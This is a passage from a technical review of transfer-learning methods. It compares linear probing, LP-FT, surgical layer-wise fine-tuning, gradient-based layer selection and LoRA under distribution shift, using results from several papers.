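FMoW was the only dataset where the order reversed, with fine-tuning scoring 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%. It was also the dataset where the features changed in a way that contradicted the prediction. One dataset is weak evidence, but fine-tuning may have originally done worse there because of a poorly chosen learning rate or stopping point rather than distortion.

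Probing should also lose its advantage when the pretrained features are worse. For Living-17, Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2 with a MoCo-v1 model that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then did better than probing on the shifted images, with its accuracy falling from 78% to 71% while probing's fell from 82% to 66%. This is a single comparison, but it agrees with the theory's requirement that the features be good.

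When the pretrained features are good, giving the head a higher learning rate than the other layers should reduce how much fine-tuning distorts them. On Living-17, a head learning rate ten times higher raised full fine-tuning's accuracy on shifted images from 77.7% to 80.4%, closing more than half of the gap to linear probing.

These tests do not rule out learning rate as a confound. In the ImageNet experiments, Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates for the second stage of LP-FT that were ten times lower than those for full fine-tuning, and they had found that lower rates suited LP-FT on the other datasets too. These smaller steps could account for part of the smaller movement under LP-FT.

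### How long to train the head

The main objection to LP-FT is that it can preserve features that ought to change. A fully trained head may fit the training data so well that little error remains to drive the second stage. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, made this argument with an approximate bound,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_T - z_0\| \;\le\; c\;\mathbb{E}\,\|e_y - p_0\|,$$

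where $z_0$ and $z_T$ are an input's features before and after fine-tuning, and $c$ is a constant. The vector $p_0$ holds the predicted class probabilities when fine-tuning begins, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They call the average on the right the "energy" available for changing the features. Longer probing usually lowers it.

Their answer is to stop training the head before it converges. They trained heads for anywhere from 0 to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), fine-tuned the whole network from each, and chose the best length on validation data. Here are four of their ten combinations of pretraining and target data, with accuracies in percent:

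| Pretraining → target data | Head's training accuracy | Fine-tuned after no probing | After 200 epochs of probing | After the chosen length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (MoCo) → Flowers | 59.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet (labels) → STL | 96.3 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 75.2 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → Flowers | 7.0 | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |

Probing for 200 epochs did worse than not probing at all in six of the ten combinations. The probe length chosen by the search did better than both in all ten, but the search included 0 and 200 epochs as options, so its choice was unlikely to do much worse than either. These tests used new images from the target datasets, so they don't show whether a shorter probe also preserves accuracy on shifted data.

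The results support early stopping more than the energy explanation. In the worst failure, transfer from CIFAR-10 to Flowers, the probed head had reached only 7% training accuracy, so plenty of error remained to change the features. A head fitted to unsuitable features may instead have changed them in an unhelpful way. In the case with the least remaining error, transfer from labelled ImageNet to STL, long probing lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

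Ren and colleagues also tested a second remedy. They trained heads on softened labels, which give the correct class a little less than full probability, and then switched to ordinary labels for fine-tuning. Some error therefore remains however long the head trains. After 200 epochs of probing, softened labels raised accuracy from 97.4% to 98.0% for a model pretrained on labelled ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL, but lowered it from 44.0% to 42.3% for one pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on Flowers. They recommend softened labels only when the features are already good and the head quickly reaches training accuracy above 90%.

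Discarding the upper features can improve accuracy when they are wrong for the task. Ren and colleagues reinitialized the last three blocks of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and treated them as part of the head. This raised accuracy from 59.7% to 68.1% on a dataset of simple line drawings. On photographs of real objects, it lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 76.7%, presumably because the discarded features were useful.

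Researchers also tested whether features stay compatible with heads from runs that used different amounts of probing. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits, adapted it to distorted digits after seven different lengths of probing, and paired each run's head with every run's lower layers, making 49 combinations. Heads from other runs didn't work on lower layers that had trained with little or no probing. After longer probing, the heads were nearly interchangeable, so moderate probing seems to let the features change while staying compatible with other heads.

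### Language models

Tests on text show more clearly that small feature changes don't guarantee good accuracy. Tomihari and Sato tuned the language model RoBERTa on 3,000 Amazon reviews labelled by sentiment, and tested it on three other sentiment datasets. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
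| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |

Linear probing came last on all three shifts, the reverse of most of the image results. The frozen features were probably not good enough, as with MoCo-v1, since probing was also well behind on the Amazon reviews. LP-FT changed the features seven to ten times less than full fine-tuning, but its average accuracy on the shifted data was only 0.7 points higher, within the variation between runs.

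LP-FT did better than full fine-tuning on five of eight standard language-understanding tasks without a distribution shift, worse on two and the same on one. Its largest gain, 3.2 points, was on a dataset with only 225 training examples.

Learning rate alone does not seem to explain why LP-FT changed the features less than full fine-tuning in these experiments. For the Amazon reviews, LP-FT used one-tenth the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so smaller steps may have reduced the change. But on RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence implies another, both methods used the same learning rate and LP-FT still changed the features only about one-sixth as much. Tomihari and Sato also multiplied the head's weights by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger weights nearly always led to smaller feature changes, with or without linear probing first, as their kernel analysis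 predicts.

### Replications and failures since 2025

The clearest recent replication comes from federated learning, in which several organizations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each may then fine-tune the shared model on its own records. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning methods for this setting on seven datasets. During full fine-tuning, accuracy on an organization's own data rose or held steady, while accuracy on the others' data fell. Lower learning rates, sparser updates and a penalty on moving away from the shared model did not stop the fall. LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning) changed the features less and balanced the two accuracies better.

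The shared model already has a trained head, so a random head can't be the cause here. Chen and colleagues' theoretical analysis instead allows the correct function to differ between organizations. A head that suits the combined data can then be wrong for any single organization, and probing first can correct it.

LP-FT failed in a setting where the original head should still have worked. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, tuned PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on nine shifted datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 62.6%, LP-FT 59.3% and probing 55.0%. On the three datasets furthest from the training data, LP-FT was 6.5 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. (All of these methods used LoRA, so the second stage of LP-FT was not full fine-tuning.)

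Huang and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is robust here because it keeps the same model structure and loss as pretraining. This setup has no randomly initialized head to cause the distortion that the linear theory predicts. Linear probing first may even have hurt, by fitting a broadly useful head to a narrower dataset before the other layers could adapt.

Results on small datasets are also mixed. *RoFt-Mol* (2025) compares fine-tuning methods for models of molecules. In one set of tests with 500 training examples, LP-FT scored 78.6 on average, against 78.3 for surgical fine-tuning and 72.2 for probing. In another set it scored 77.7, behind surgical fine-tuning at 79.5 and barely ahead of probing at 77.1.

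The best method also depends on the type of shift. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained image networks and six datasets with little training data. The test images contained noise, blur or small changes designed to fool the classifier, and training also included deliberately altered images. Full fine-tuning did best overall. Ordinary pretrained features are often sensitive to such changes, and training only a new head can do little to correct that. But networks that had already learned robust features in pretraining did best with only linear probing or a few epochs of full fine-tuning.

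### Other ways to start the head

Initializing the head well can also help when the goal is robustness to attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tests a version of LP-FT that uses adversarially altered images in both stages. On photographs of dog breeds, its accuracy under attack averaged 23.6 points higher than that of full fine-tuning alone for smaller alterations and 11.7 points higher for larger ones. A fast one-step method of altering the images worked about as well for training the initial head as a slower method that takes repeated steps.

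*Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) skips the probing stage and sets the head's starting weights to the average frozen features of each class's training images. *FACT* (2026) builds on LP-FT, using linear probing and then full fine-tuning as parts of a three-phase method for very small labelled datasets.

A probe can also use features from intermediate layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) examines a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. The last layer's features worked well on data close to the training distribution, but intermediate layers' features became more useful as the shift grew. Comparisons that probe only the last layer may therefore underestimate how well frozen features can perform on shifted data.

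## Which layers to tune for which kind of shift

Surgical fine-tuning is an alternative to full fine-tuning and linear probing. Lee and colleagues proposed a general rule for it, which is to tune the layers that correspond to what changed in the data and freeze the rest.

Shifts can be sorted into three kinds. An input-level shift, such as blur or frost, changes the pixels but not the objects. A feature-level shift keeps the same classes but changes their members, such as new kinds of vegetable in the class "vegetables". An output-level shift changes how features relate to labels. The proposed rule is to tune early layers for input-level shifts, middle layers for feature-level shifts, and the last layer for output-level shifts. The reasoning comes from research on causation. If separate mechanisms produce the data and a shift alters only one of them, only the matching part of the network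 should need to change.

### What a single layer can repair

Two propositions support the rule for the first and last layers. Both concern a two-layer ReLU network, $v^\top \phi(Bx)$, whose pretrained weights $v_{\text{src}}$ and $B_{\text{src}}$ fit the source data exactly.

In Proposition 1, each target input is $Ax$, where $x$ is a source input and $A$ is an invertible matrix, and the label stays the same. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur are shifts of this type, but pixelation isn't because it destroys information that no matrix can restore. Setting the first layer to $B = B_{\text{src}}A^{-1}$ undoes the shift, since $BAx = B_{\text{src}}x$, so the old head predicts the correct label.

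Tuning only the head may not be enough. For example, suppose that $A = -I$, which flips the sign of every input, and that all the entries of $B_{\text{src}}x$ are positive on the source data. On the target data they are all negative, so the ReLU sets every feature to zero, and the network outputs zero whatever the head is.

In Proposition 2 the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number $t$. The head $v = t\,v_{\text{src}}$ fits the new labels exactly. Here the first layer may not be enough. Let $t = -1$, and suppose that the source labels and the pretrained head weights are all positive. ReLU features are never negative, so no choice of $B$ can make the output negative, as the new labels require. (The main text of the paper misprints the end of this proposition as a loss of zero. The appendix has the correct version, a loss above zero.)

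Both counterexamples reverse a sign. If $t$ is positive, the first layer can also do the rescaling, with $B = t\,B_{\text{src}}$, because a positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged. The choice then depends on which layer can be tuned to the right solution from a few examples, which the propositions don't cover.

The three-weight network from the beginning shows the difference, and adding a ReLU to it changes nothing if its inputs are never negative. If all the labels double, the correct prediction on axis 2 is 2. After fitting the one example on axis 1, head tuning predicts 2, full fine-tuning predicts 1.41 and first-layer tuning predicts 1. First-layer tuning, the method that Theorem 1 favours, does worst here because it freezes the head, which is the layer that had to change.

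The kind of shift doesn't determine which layer to tune, though. The earlier half-brightness case is an input-level shift, yet it too calls for tuning the head. If only the first input is halved, the correct weights are $(2, 1)$. First-layer tuning then gets axis 2 right, and head tuning is off by 1 there. The same training example is consistent with all three shifts.

### Results on image datasets

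Lee and colleagues tested the rule by training networks on source data and then tuning one block of layers at a time on a small target set. Their ResNet-26 has three convolutional blocks and their ResNet-50 has four, each followed by a last layer. Accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Target images | All layers | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | 1,000 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
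| ImageNet-C | Input | 5,000 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | 850 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 1,500 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Waterbirds | Output | 400 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Output | 400 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C contain corrupted photographs. Living-17 and Entity-30 again test unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes, but here those varieties are also in the fine-tuning data. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the source photographs appear on water, so the background becomes a misleading clue. CelebA has a similar link between hair colour and gender. The target sets for both datasets break these links by including every combination equally often.

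Tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new varieties, and the last layer for misleading clues. Tuning the last layer also worked best on CIFAR-Flip, the test with renumbered classes, where it reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for full fine-tuning.

The location of the best block is more consistent than the size of its advantage over full fine-tuning, which depends on the network as well as the shift. On Living-17, tuning the best block of a ResNet-50 beat full fine-tuning by 0.4 points, less than the standard error of the full fine-tuning result. Tuning a middle block of a CLIP vision transformer reached 86.1% on the same dataset, 8.8 points above the 77.3% from full fine-tuning.

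Two other datasets contain naturally occurring shifts. Camelyon17 has medical images from different hospitals, and the FMoW test uses satellite images of Africa. The target sets had only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW (one per type of land use). Lee and colleagues tuned CLIP vision transformers with SGD and with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

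| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding (first layer) | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
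| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

Under SGD, the results fit the rule. Tuning the embedding layer worked best for the shift between hospitals, which differ in lighting, because that is close to an input-level shift. Regions differ in the shape and spacing of their buildings, so tuning later blocks worked best there.

With AdamW, tuning the embedding layer beat full fine-tuning on Camelyon17 by only 0.5 points, down from 3.3. On FMoW, full fine-tuning of the smaller model became unstable and ended 12.5 points below no tuning. Full fine-tuning of the larger model gave the highest accuracy, but its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The AdamW networks were also trained on the source data with AdamW and were more accurate before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect during fine-tuning.

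### Damage in a known place

Real shifts may affect several layers at once. To create shifts with a known location, Lee and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the weights of one block, and then tuned each block in turn on clean images. The columns show where they added the noise:

| Layers tuned | First block | Second block | Third block | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
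| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Tuning the damaged block worked best in the first three columns. In the fourth, tuning the third block worked as well as tuning the damaged last layer, presumably because the features could adapt to the noisy head. So the best layer to tune is not always the one that changed.

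In the grid, full fine-tuning scored at most 4.7 points below tuning only the damaged block, while tuning the wrong block could lose 65 points. Tuning everything is therefore the better choice when the location of the damage is unknown. This test favours the rule more than most real shifts would, because the undamaged blocks were already right for the task.

### Adapting without labels

Freezing layers can matter more when there are no target labels to correct mistakes. MEMO adapts a network without labels, one test image at a time. It makes altered copies of the image, averages the network's predictions for them, and adjusts the weights to make that average more confident. The episodic version resets the weights to their pretrained values after every image, while the online version lets the changes accumulate.

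| Layers adapted on ImageNet-C | Episodic (%) | Online (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | – |
| All | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 46.5 | 46.5 |

On ImageNet-C, adapting all the layers online made the network's accuracy collapse, while adapting only the first block improved it. But Lee and colleagues took their settings from the original work on MEMO, which resets the weights after each image, and did not tune them. A smaller learning rate might have prevented the collapse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where they did tune the settings, adapting all the layers online raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.7%, and adapting only the first layer raised it to 75.4%.

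The best layer to tune can also depend on the training loss. In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) adapted one block of a ResNet-18 at a time, using two losses that need no labels. A block that helped on one shift could hurt on another, and changing the loss could change which block was best for the same shift, so the kind of shift alone does not determine which block to tune.

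The proposed remedy, GALA, chooses a layer for each test image. It measures the angle between a layer's proposed update and the layer's total movement including that update, and skips the layer if the angle is too large. On a changing sequence of CIFAR-10 corruptions, adapting all layers raised the error rate from 43.5% to about 89%. GALA instead lowered it to 28.7% with one loss and 20.5% with the other.

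### The effect of more data

Like linear probing, surgical fine-tuning loses some of its advantage over full fine-tuning as the target set grows. On CIFAR-C, Lee and colleagues found that tuning early layers helped with as few as one image per class, and that the gap between tuning only the first block and tuning the whole network narrowed as they added images.

Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (2020). Their task was to separate the brain from the skull in MRI scans from six sources, which differ mostly in image intensity. Tuning the first layers beat tuning the last ones in almost every comparison, but it beat tuning the whole network only when labelled scans were very scarce.

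In *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation*, Zakazov, Shirokikh and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to select, for each image, either a frozen or a trainable copy of each block. They penalized the use of trainable copies to discourage unnecessary changes. With 8 to 270 labelled slices, the penalty significantly improved the results, but with 800 slices the best penalty was close to zero.

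This method performed about as well as the better of first-layer and full fine-tuning at every data size. It mostly chose blocks in the first half of the network, though not exactly the first layers. Knowing that scanners differ in intensity was enough to predict roughly which part of the network to tune, but not which layer.

### Choosing layers from their gradients

The most direct way to choose a block is cross-validation, which means tuning each block separately and keeping the one that does best on held-out target data. This requires one run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested two criteria that need only a single run, computing each criterion separately for every weight matrix or bias vector.

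The relative gradient norm divides the size of the gradient by the size of the weights,

$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2},$$

where $\theta$ is the layer's weights and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. A large value means that the target data call for a large change relative to the existing weights. The method based on it, Auto-RGN, rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 at every epoch and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. It therefore slows layers down rather than choosing a fixed set to freeze.

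Auto-SNR computes each layer's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared average of the gradient values divided by their variance. The ratio is meant to identify layers where the examples agree on the direction of change. Auto-SNR freezes layers whose ratio falls below a threshold, which is an extra setting to tune. The printed formula takes the average and variance over a layer's weights for each input, but the text describes noise across inputs, so the formula's indices may be swapped.

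The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Cross-validation | Auto-RGN | Auto-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-C | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Living-17 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Entity-30 | +1.9 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-Flip | +7.9 | +1.8 | −68.6 |
| Waterbirds | +1.9 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| CelebA | +4.0 | 0.0 | −3.7 |

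Auto-RGN never did worse than full fine-tuning on the seven datasets, but its average gain was 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for cross-validation. It gained nothing on Waterbirds or CelebA, where tuning the last layer alone helped. Auto-SNR did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven. Its accuracy on CIFAR-Flip was 17.3%, which suggests that it froze layers that needed to change.

In the noise experiment, Auto-RGN did much better. It gave the highest weights to the damaged block and reached between 92.0% and 92.8% in all four cases. In three of them, it matched or beat the best single block. Damage confined to one block may be easier to locate from gradients than a shift spread over several.

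Relative gradient norm depends on the scale of the layers as well as on the shift, so it can favour the wrong layer. In the label-doubling network with $v = 1$ and $b = (1, 1)$, the ratio is 2 for the head and 1.41 for the first layer, so the criterion correctly favours the head. Doubling the head and halving the feature weights leaves every prediction the same, but the ratio becomes 0.5 for the head and 5.66 for the first layer, so the criterion now favours the first layer.

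### Later tests of the criteria

Auto-RGN has a mixed record outside the original experiments. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, compared it with full fine-tuning on nine datasets, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Auto-RGN was more accurate on five and less accurate on four. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on images of skin lesions, and the largest loss was 2.3 points, on textures.

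Davila and colleagues' own method searches for which layers to freeze and what learning rate to use for each of the others. It had the highest accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, but they reported the best result from the search's top five settings, which may overstate its accuracy. On four datasets, the search left more than 99% of the weights trainable. On one of these, a set of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 85.3% with ordinary full fine-tuning to 91.7%. Freezing can explain very little of that gain, so the different learning rates probably produced most of it.

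In Sahoo and colleagues' tests without labels, Auto-RGN was more accurate on average than adapting all layers for all four combinations of network and loss, but for three of the four it was less accurate than no adaptation. Auto-SNR performed about as well as adapting all layers.

In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) tested whether choosing layers by gradient beats choosing them at random, using one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The test retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three of the network's seven layer groups. A ranking by gradient size on misclassified images had picked one of these sets, and an earlier version of the paper had presented this ranking as a way to find the layers to repair.

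That set came eleventh. Of the 453 initial errors, it corrected 7 more than it introduced, compared with 18 more for the best set. A randomly chosen set would do at least as well 31% of the time. The three best sets all included a normalization layer that ranked sixth of seven by gradient.

The ranking did contain some information. Sets that included the top-ranked group corrected 6.2 errors on average, and sets without it added 1.4. The worst sets, which added 13 to 20 errors, consisted mostly of low-ranked groups.

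This is limited evidence against Auto-RGN. There was no distribution shift, so no part of the network obviously needed to change, and all 35 results were within about 0.2 percentage points of the starting accuracy. Pasichnyk also ranked layers by gradient size without dividing it by the size of the weights. But the experiment shows why beating full fine-tuning is not enough to validate a selection method, since many other sets of layers might have beaten it too.

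### When the frozen layers needed to change

Freezing does worst when the pretrained features lack something the new task needs. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Davila and colleagues got 44.1% from linear probing and 95.6% from full fine-tuning. The network had learned its features from ImageNet photographs, and they did not separate the digits well.

Simulations of airflow are a less extreme case. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the flow around wing sections, which takes much less computation than solving the equations each time. They pretrained it on 254,909 simulations of one family of shapes and fine-tuned it on 1,000 simulations of another. A second target set also modelled the transition from smooth to turbulent flow, which the pretraining data had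 not included.

They spent the 1,000 simulations in two ways, either on many shapes or on many flow conditions for fewer shapes. The table gives the average error in predicted lift, where lower is better:

| Weights trained | Same physics, many shapes | Same physics, fewer shapes | New physics, many shapes | New physics, fewer shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without pretraining | 0.0453 | 0.0537 | 0.0528 | 0.0605 |
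| Normalization and head | 0.0478 | 0.0566 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Added modules, pretrained weights frozen | 0.0353 | 0.0412 | 0.0464 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (decoder) | 0.0358 | 0.0399 | 0.0479 | 0.0493 |
| All, after pretraining | 0.0329 | 0.0387 | 0.0421 | 0.0478 |

Full fine-tuning had the lowest error in all four columns. Tuning only the normalization layers and the head was generally no better than discarding the pretrained weights, so rescaling the old features wasn't enough. The frozen features were still valuable, since added modules recovered 83% of the benefit of full fine-tuning in the second column but did very badly when the frozen weights were random.

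Full fine-tuning beat the best frozen alternative by about 2% to 9%. Each result comes from a single sample of training data, so the smaller leads may be due to chance. Pochinapeddi and colleagues did not report tuning only the first half of the network, so some other block might have done better. Their results are evidence against freezing most of the pretrained network in this case, and less direct evidence against choosing a block to tune.

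### Can the kind of shift be known in advance?

Experimenters know what changed when they corrupt images artificially, but they may classify a shift in real data after seeing the results. Differences between regions in satellite images, for example, could plausibly count as input-level (changes in lighting and landscape) or feature-level (changes in the appearance of buildings).

The best evidence that a diagnosis is possible before tuning comes from robotics. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They changed one aspect of the task at a time, tuned each region of the model separately with the others frozen, and measured how far that region's weights moved relative to their original size.

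Changes in appearance required the largest weight changes in the vision encoder, while reworded instructions required the largest in the language part. New objects mainly affected the vision encoder and the part that produces movements. For each shift, the same region changed most in all five models and on two benchmarks. Such agreement is easier to get here than in an ordinary image classifier, because images and instructions enter these models through separate parts.

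Syed and colleagues predicted this movement without tuning, using ten unlabelled observations from the new setting. They compared the model's internal activations with stored ones from the source data, and combined the comparison with measures of how sensitive and uncertain each region was. Within a single deployment, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured movement was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Each ranking covered only three to six regions, so individual correlations are coarse.

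The predictions were useful for distributing trainable weights across regions, but not for picking a single region to tune. When appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed together, one model succeeded in 56.1% of trials if the whole budget of low-rank updates went to the region that had moved most. Spreading the same budget evenly gave 62.4%, dividing it according to the predictions gave 73.4%, and full fine-tuning gave 74.6%. A combined shift is a hard test for tuning only one region, but deployments often change in several ways at once.

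On a physical robot arm, the predicted allocation had its clearest advantage in scenes not seen during training. With it, the arm succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts, depending on the shift, compared with 2 to 11 with full fine-tuning. All methods used ten epochs of training, so stopping full fine-tuning earlier might have narrowed the gap. When objects partly hid the target, the diagnosis did not single out any region of the network, and no way of distributing the updates was clearly better than the others.

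Unlabelled data can reveal only changes in the inputs. CIFAR-Flip changes the labels but leaves the photographs the same, so detecting that the last layer needs to change requires labelled examples.

Cross-validation uses labels, but it is unreliable on small target sets. For Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues tuned on 100 images and used another 100 to choose settings. At accuracies of around 92 to 95%, the standard error on 100 images is two to three points, close to the 3.3-point gap between tuning the embedding layer and full fine-tuning under SGD. Comparing methods on the same images reduces the noise somewhat. But the labels used to choose settings could instead have doubled the training set, and the advantage of freezing tends to shrink as the training set grows.

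## Does low-rank adaptation forget less?

Surgical fine-tuning requires a guess about where the network should change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) usually avoids that guess by adding small trainable updates throughout the network. Hu and colleagues proposed it mainly to save memory and storage. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Many people now also expect it to reduce forgetting, but the evidence is mixed. In several of the comparisons that favour LoRA, the LoRA model also learned less than the model it was compared with.

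### What LoRA restricts

LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. In practice, it multiplies their product by a fixed scaling factor $s$, so the layer computes $W_0x + sBAx$. A rank-$r$ update to a $d \times k$ matrix has $r(d + k)$ trainable parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 0.8% of the matrix's original parameter count at rank 16 and 12.5% at rank 256.

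LoRA restricts three things at once:

- **The number of trainable parameters**, which is usually below 1% of the network.
- **The rank of the change.** The update to a layer can respond to at most $r$ independent directions in that layer's input.
- **Which matrices change.** Many experiments add updates only to some of the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different parts of its input, and freeze everything else.

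One can impose any of these constraints without the others. For example, training a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in full takes as many parameters as rank-16 updates to 128 such matrices, but it changes only one matrix, and that change can have any rank.

Limiting the rank can help when data are scarce. In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse one attention layer whose inputs have $D$ dimensions. Pretraining uses a number of examples proportional to $D^2$, while the rank-one update uses a number proportional to $D$. In their model, the new task differs from the old one by a rank-one change. This argument is about learning the new task from few examples, which is a separate question from forgetting.

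### Why a low-rank change can still be large

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a matrix, and it doesn't limit the size of the change. A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components, $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each component maps one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. The rank-one update $-\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$ would delete the strongest component, while adding a millionth to every diagonal entry is a full-rank change with almost no effect.

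LoRA can also disturb inputs that ordinary gradient descent on the same layer would leave alone. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix. Then the gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\,GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\,B^\top G.$$

In the usual setup, $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at random values, so the first step changes only $B$. That step changes the layer's overall weights by $-\eta s^2\, G A^\top A$, whereas full fine-tuning would change them by $-\eta G$. As in the linear models, $Gz = 0$ for any input $z$ perpendicular to all of the layer's training inputs. But $GA^\top A z$ is generally not zero, because multiplying by the random matrix $A$ doesn't usually keep $z$ perpendicular to the training inputs.

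The three-weight network from the beginning shows the effect. It computes $x_1 + x_2$, and its only training example is the input $(1, 0)$ with answer 2. With the head frozen, tuning the first layer directly leaves the prediction for $(0, 1)$ at 1. Now train the feature weights through a rank-one LoRA update with $s = 1$, where $B$ is a single number $\beta$ and $A$ is a pair $(a_1, a_2)$. This update is a small two-layer linear network, so $\beta^2 - a_1^2$ stays constant, and $a_2$ stays fixed. If $A$ starts at $(1, 1)$, training ends at $\beta = 0.79$ and the prediction for $(0, 1)$ rises to 1.79, compared with only 1.10 if $A$ starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$.

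In larger layers, the rank determines how strong this side effect is. Early in training, before $A$ has moved much, fitting one example changes the output for a perpendicular input of the same length by about $1/\sqrt{r}$ times as much as it changes the output for the example itself. That is about 25% at rank 16 and 6% at rank 256. The total change to the weights is about $\sqrt{k/r}$ times the smallest change needed to fit the example, or 16 times for rank 16 and $k = 4{,}096$. By this calculation, a higher rank should disturb unrelated inputs less for the same amount of learning. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that higher ranks generally gave a better balance between learning and forgetting in GPT-2. However, the calculation covers only one layer and one example, and longer training changes $A$ too.

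### The case that LoRA forgets less

Biderman and colleagues made the best-known case for LoRA in 2024. They tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and measured how much it forgot using three tests of common sense and science. Their datasets were large, from 73 million to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the results don't directly concern overfitting on small datasets.

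After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully tuned model scored 54.5% on the old abilities and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. But the fully tuned model solved more programming problems, 26.3% against 22.4%. The two methods were a closer match after tuning on programming questions and answers, where rank-256 LoRA solved 49.8% of the problems and full fine-tuning solved 49.7%, and LoRA forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did not reduce forgetting in the same test.

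In mathematics, however, Biderman and colleagues found that rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting over the course of training. They tuned the learning rate for each method but compared forgetting only at the rate that was best for learning. Liu and colleagues later found that the ranking can reverse when the comparison includes lower rates.

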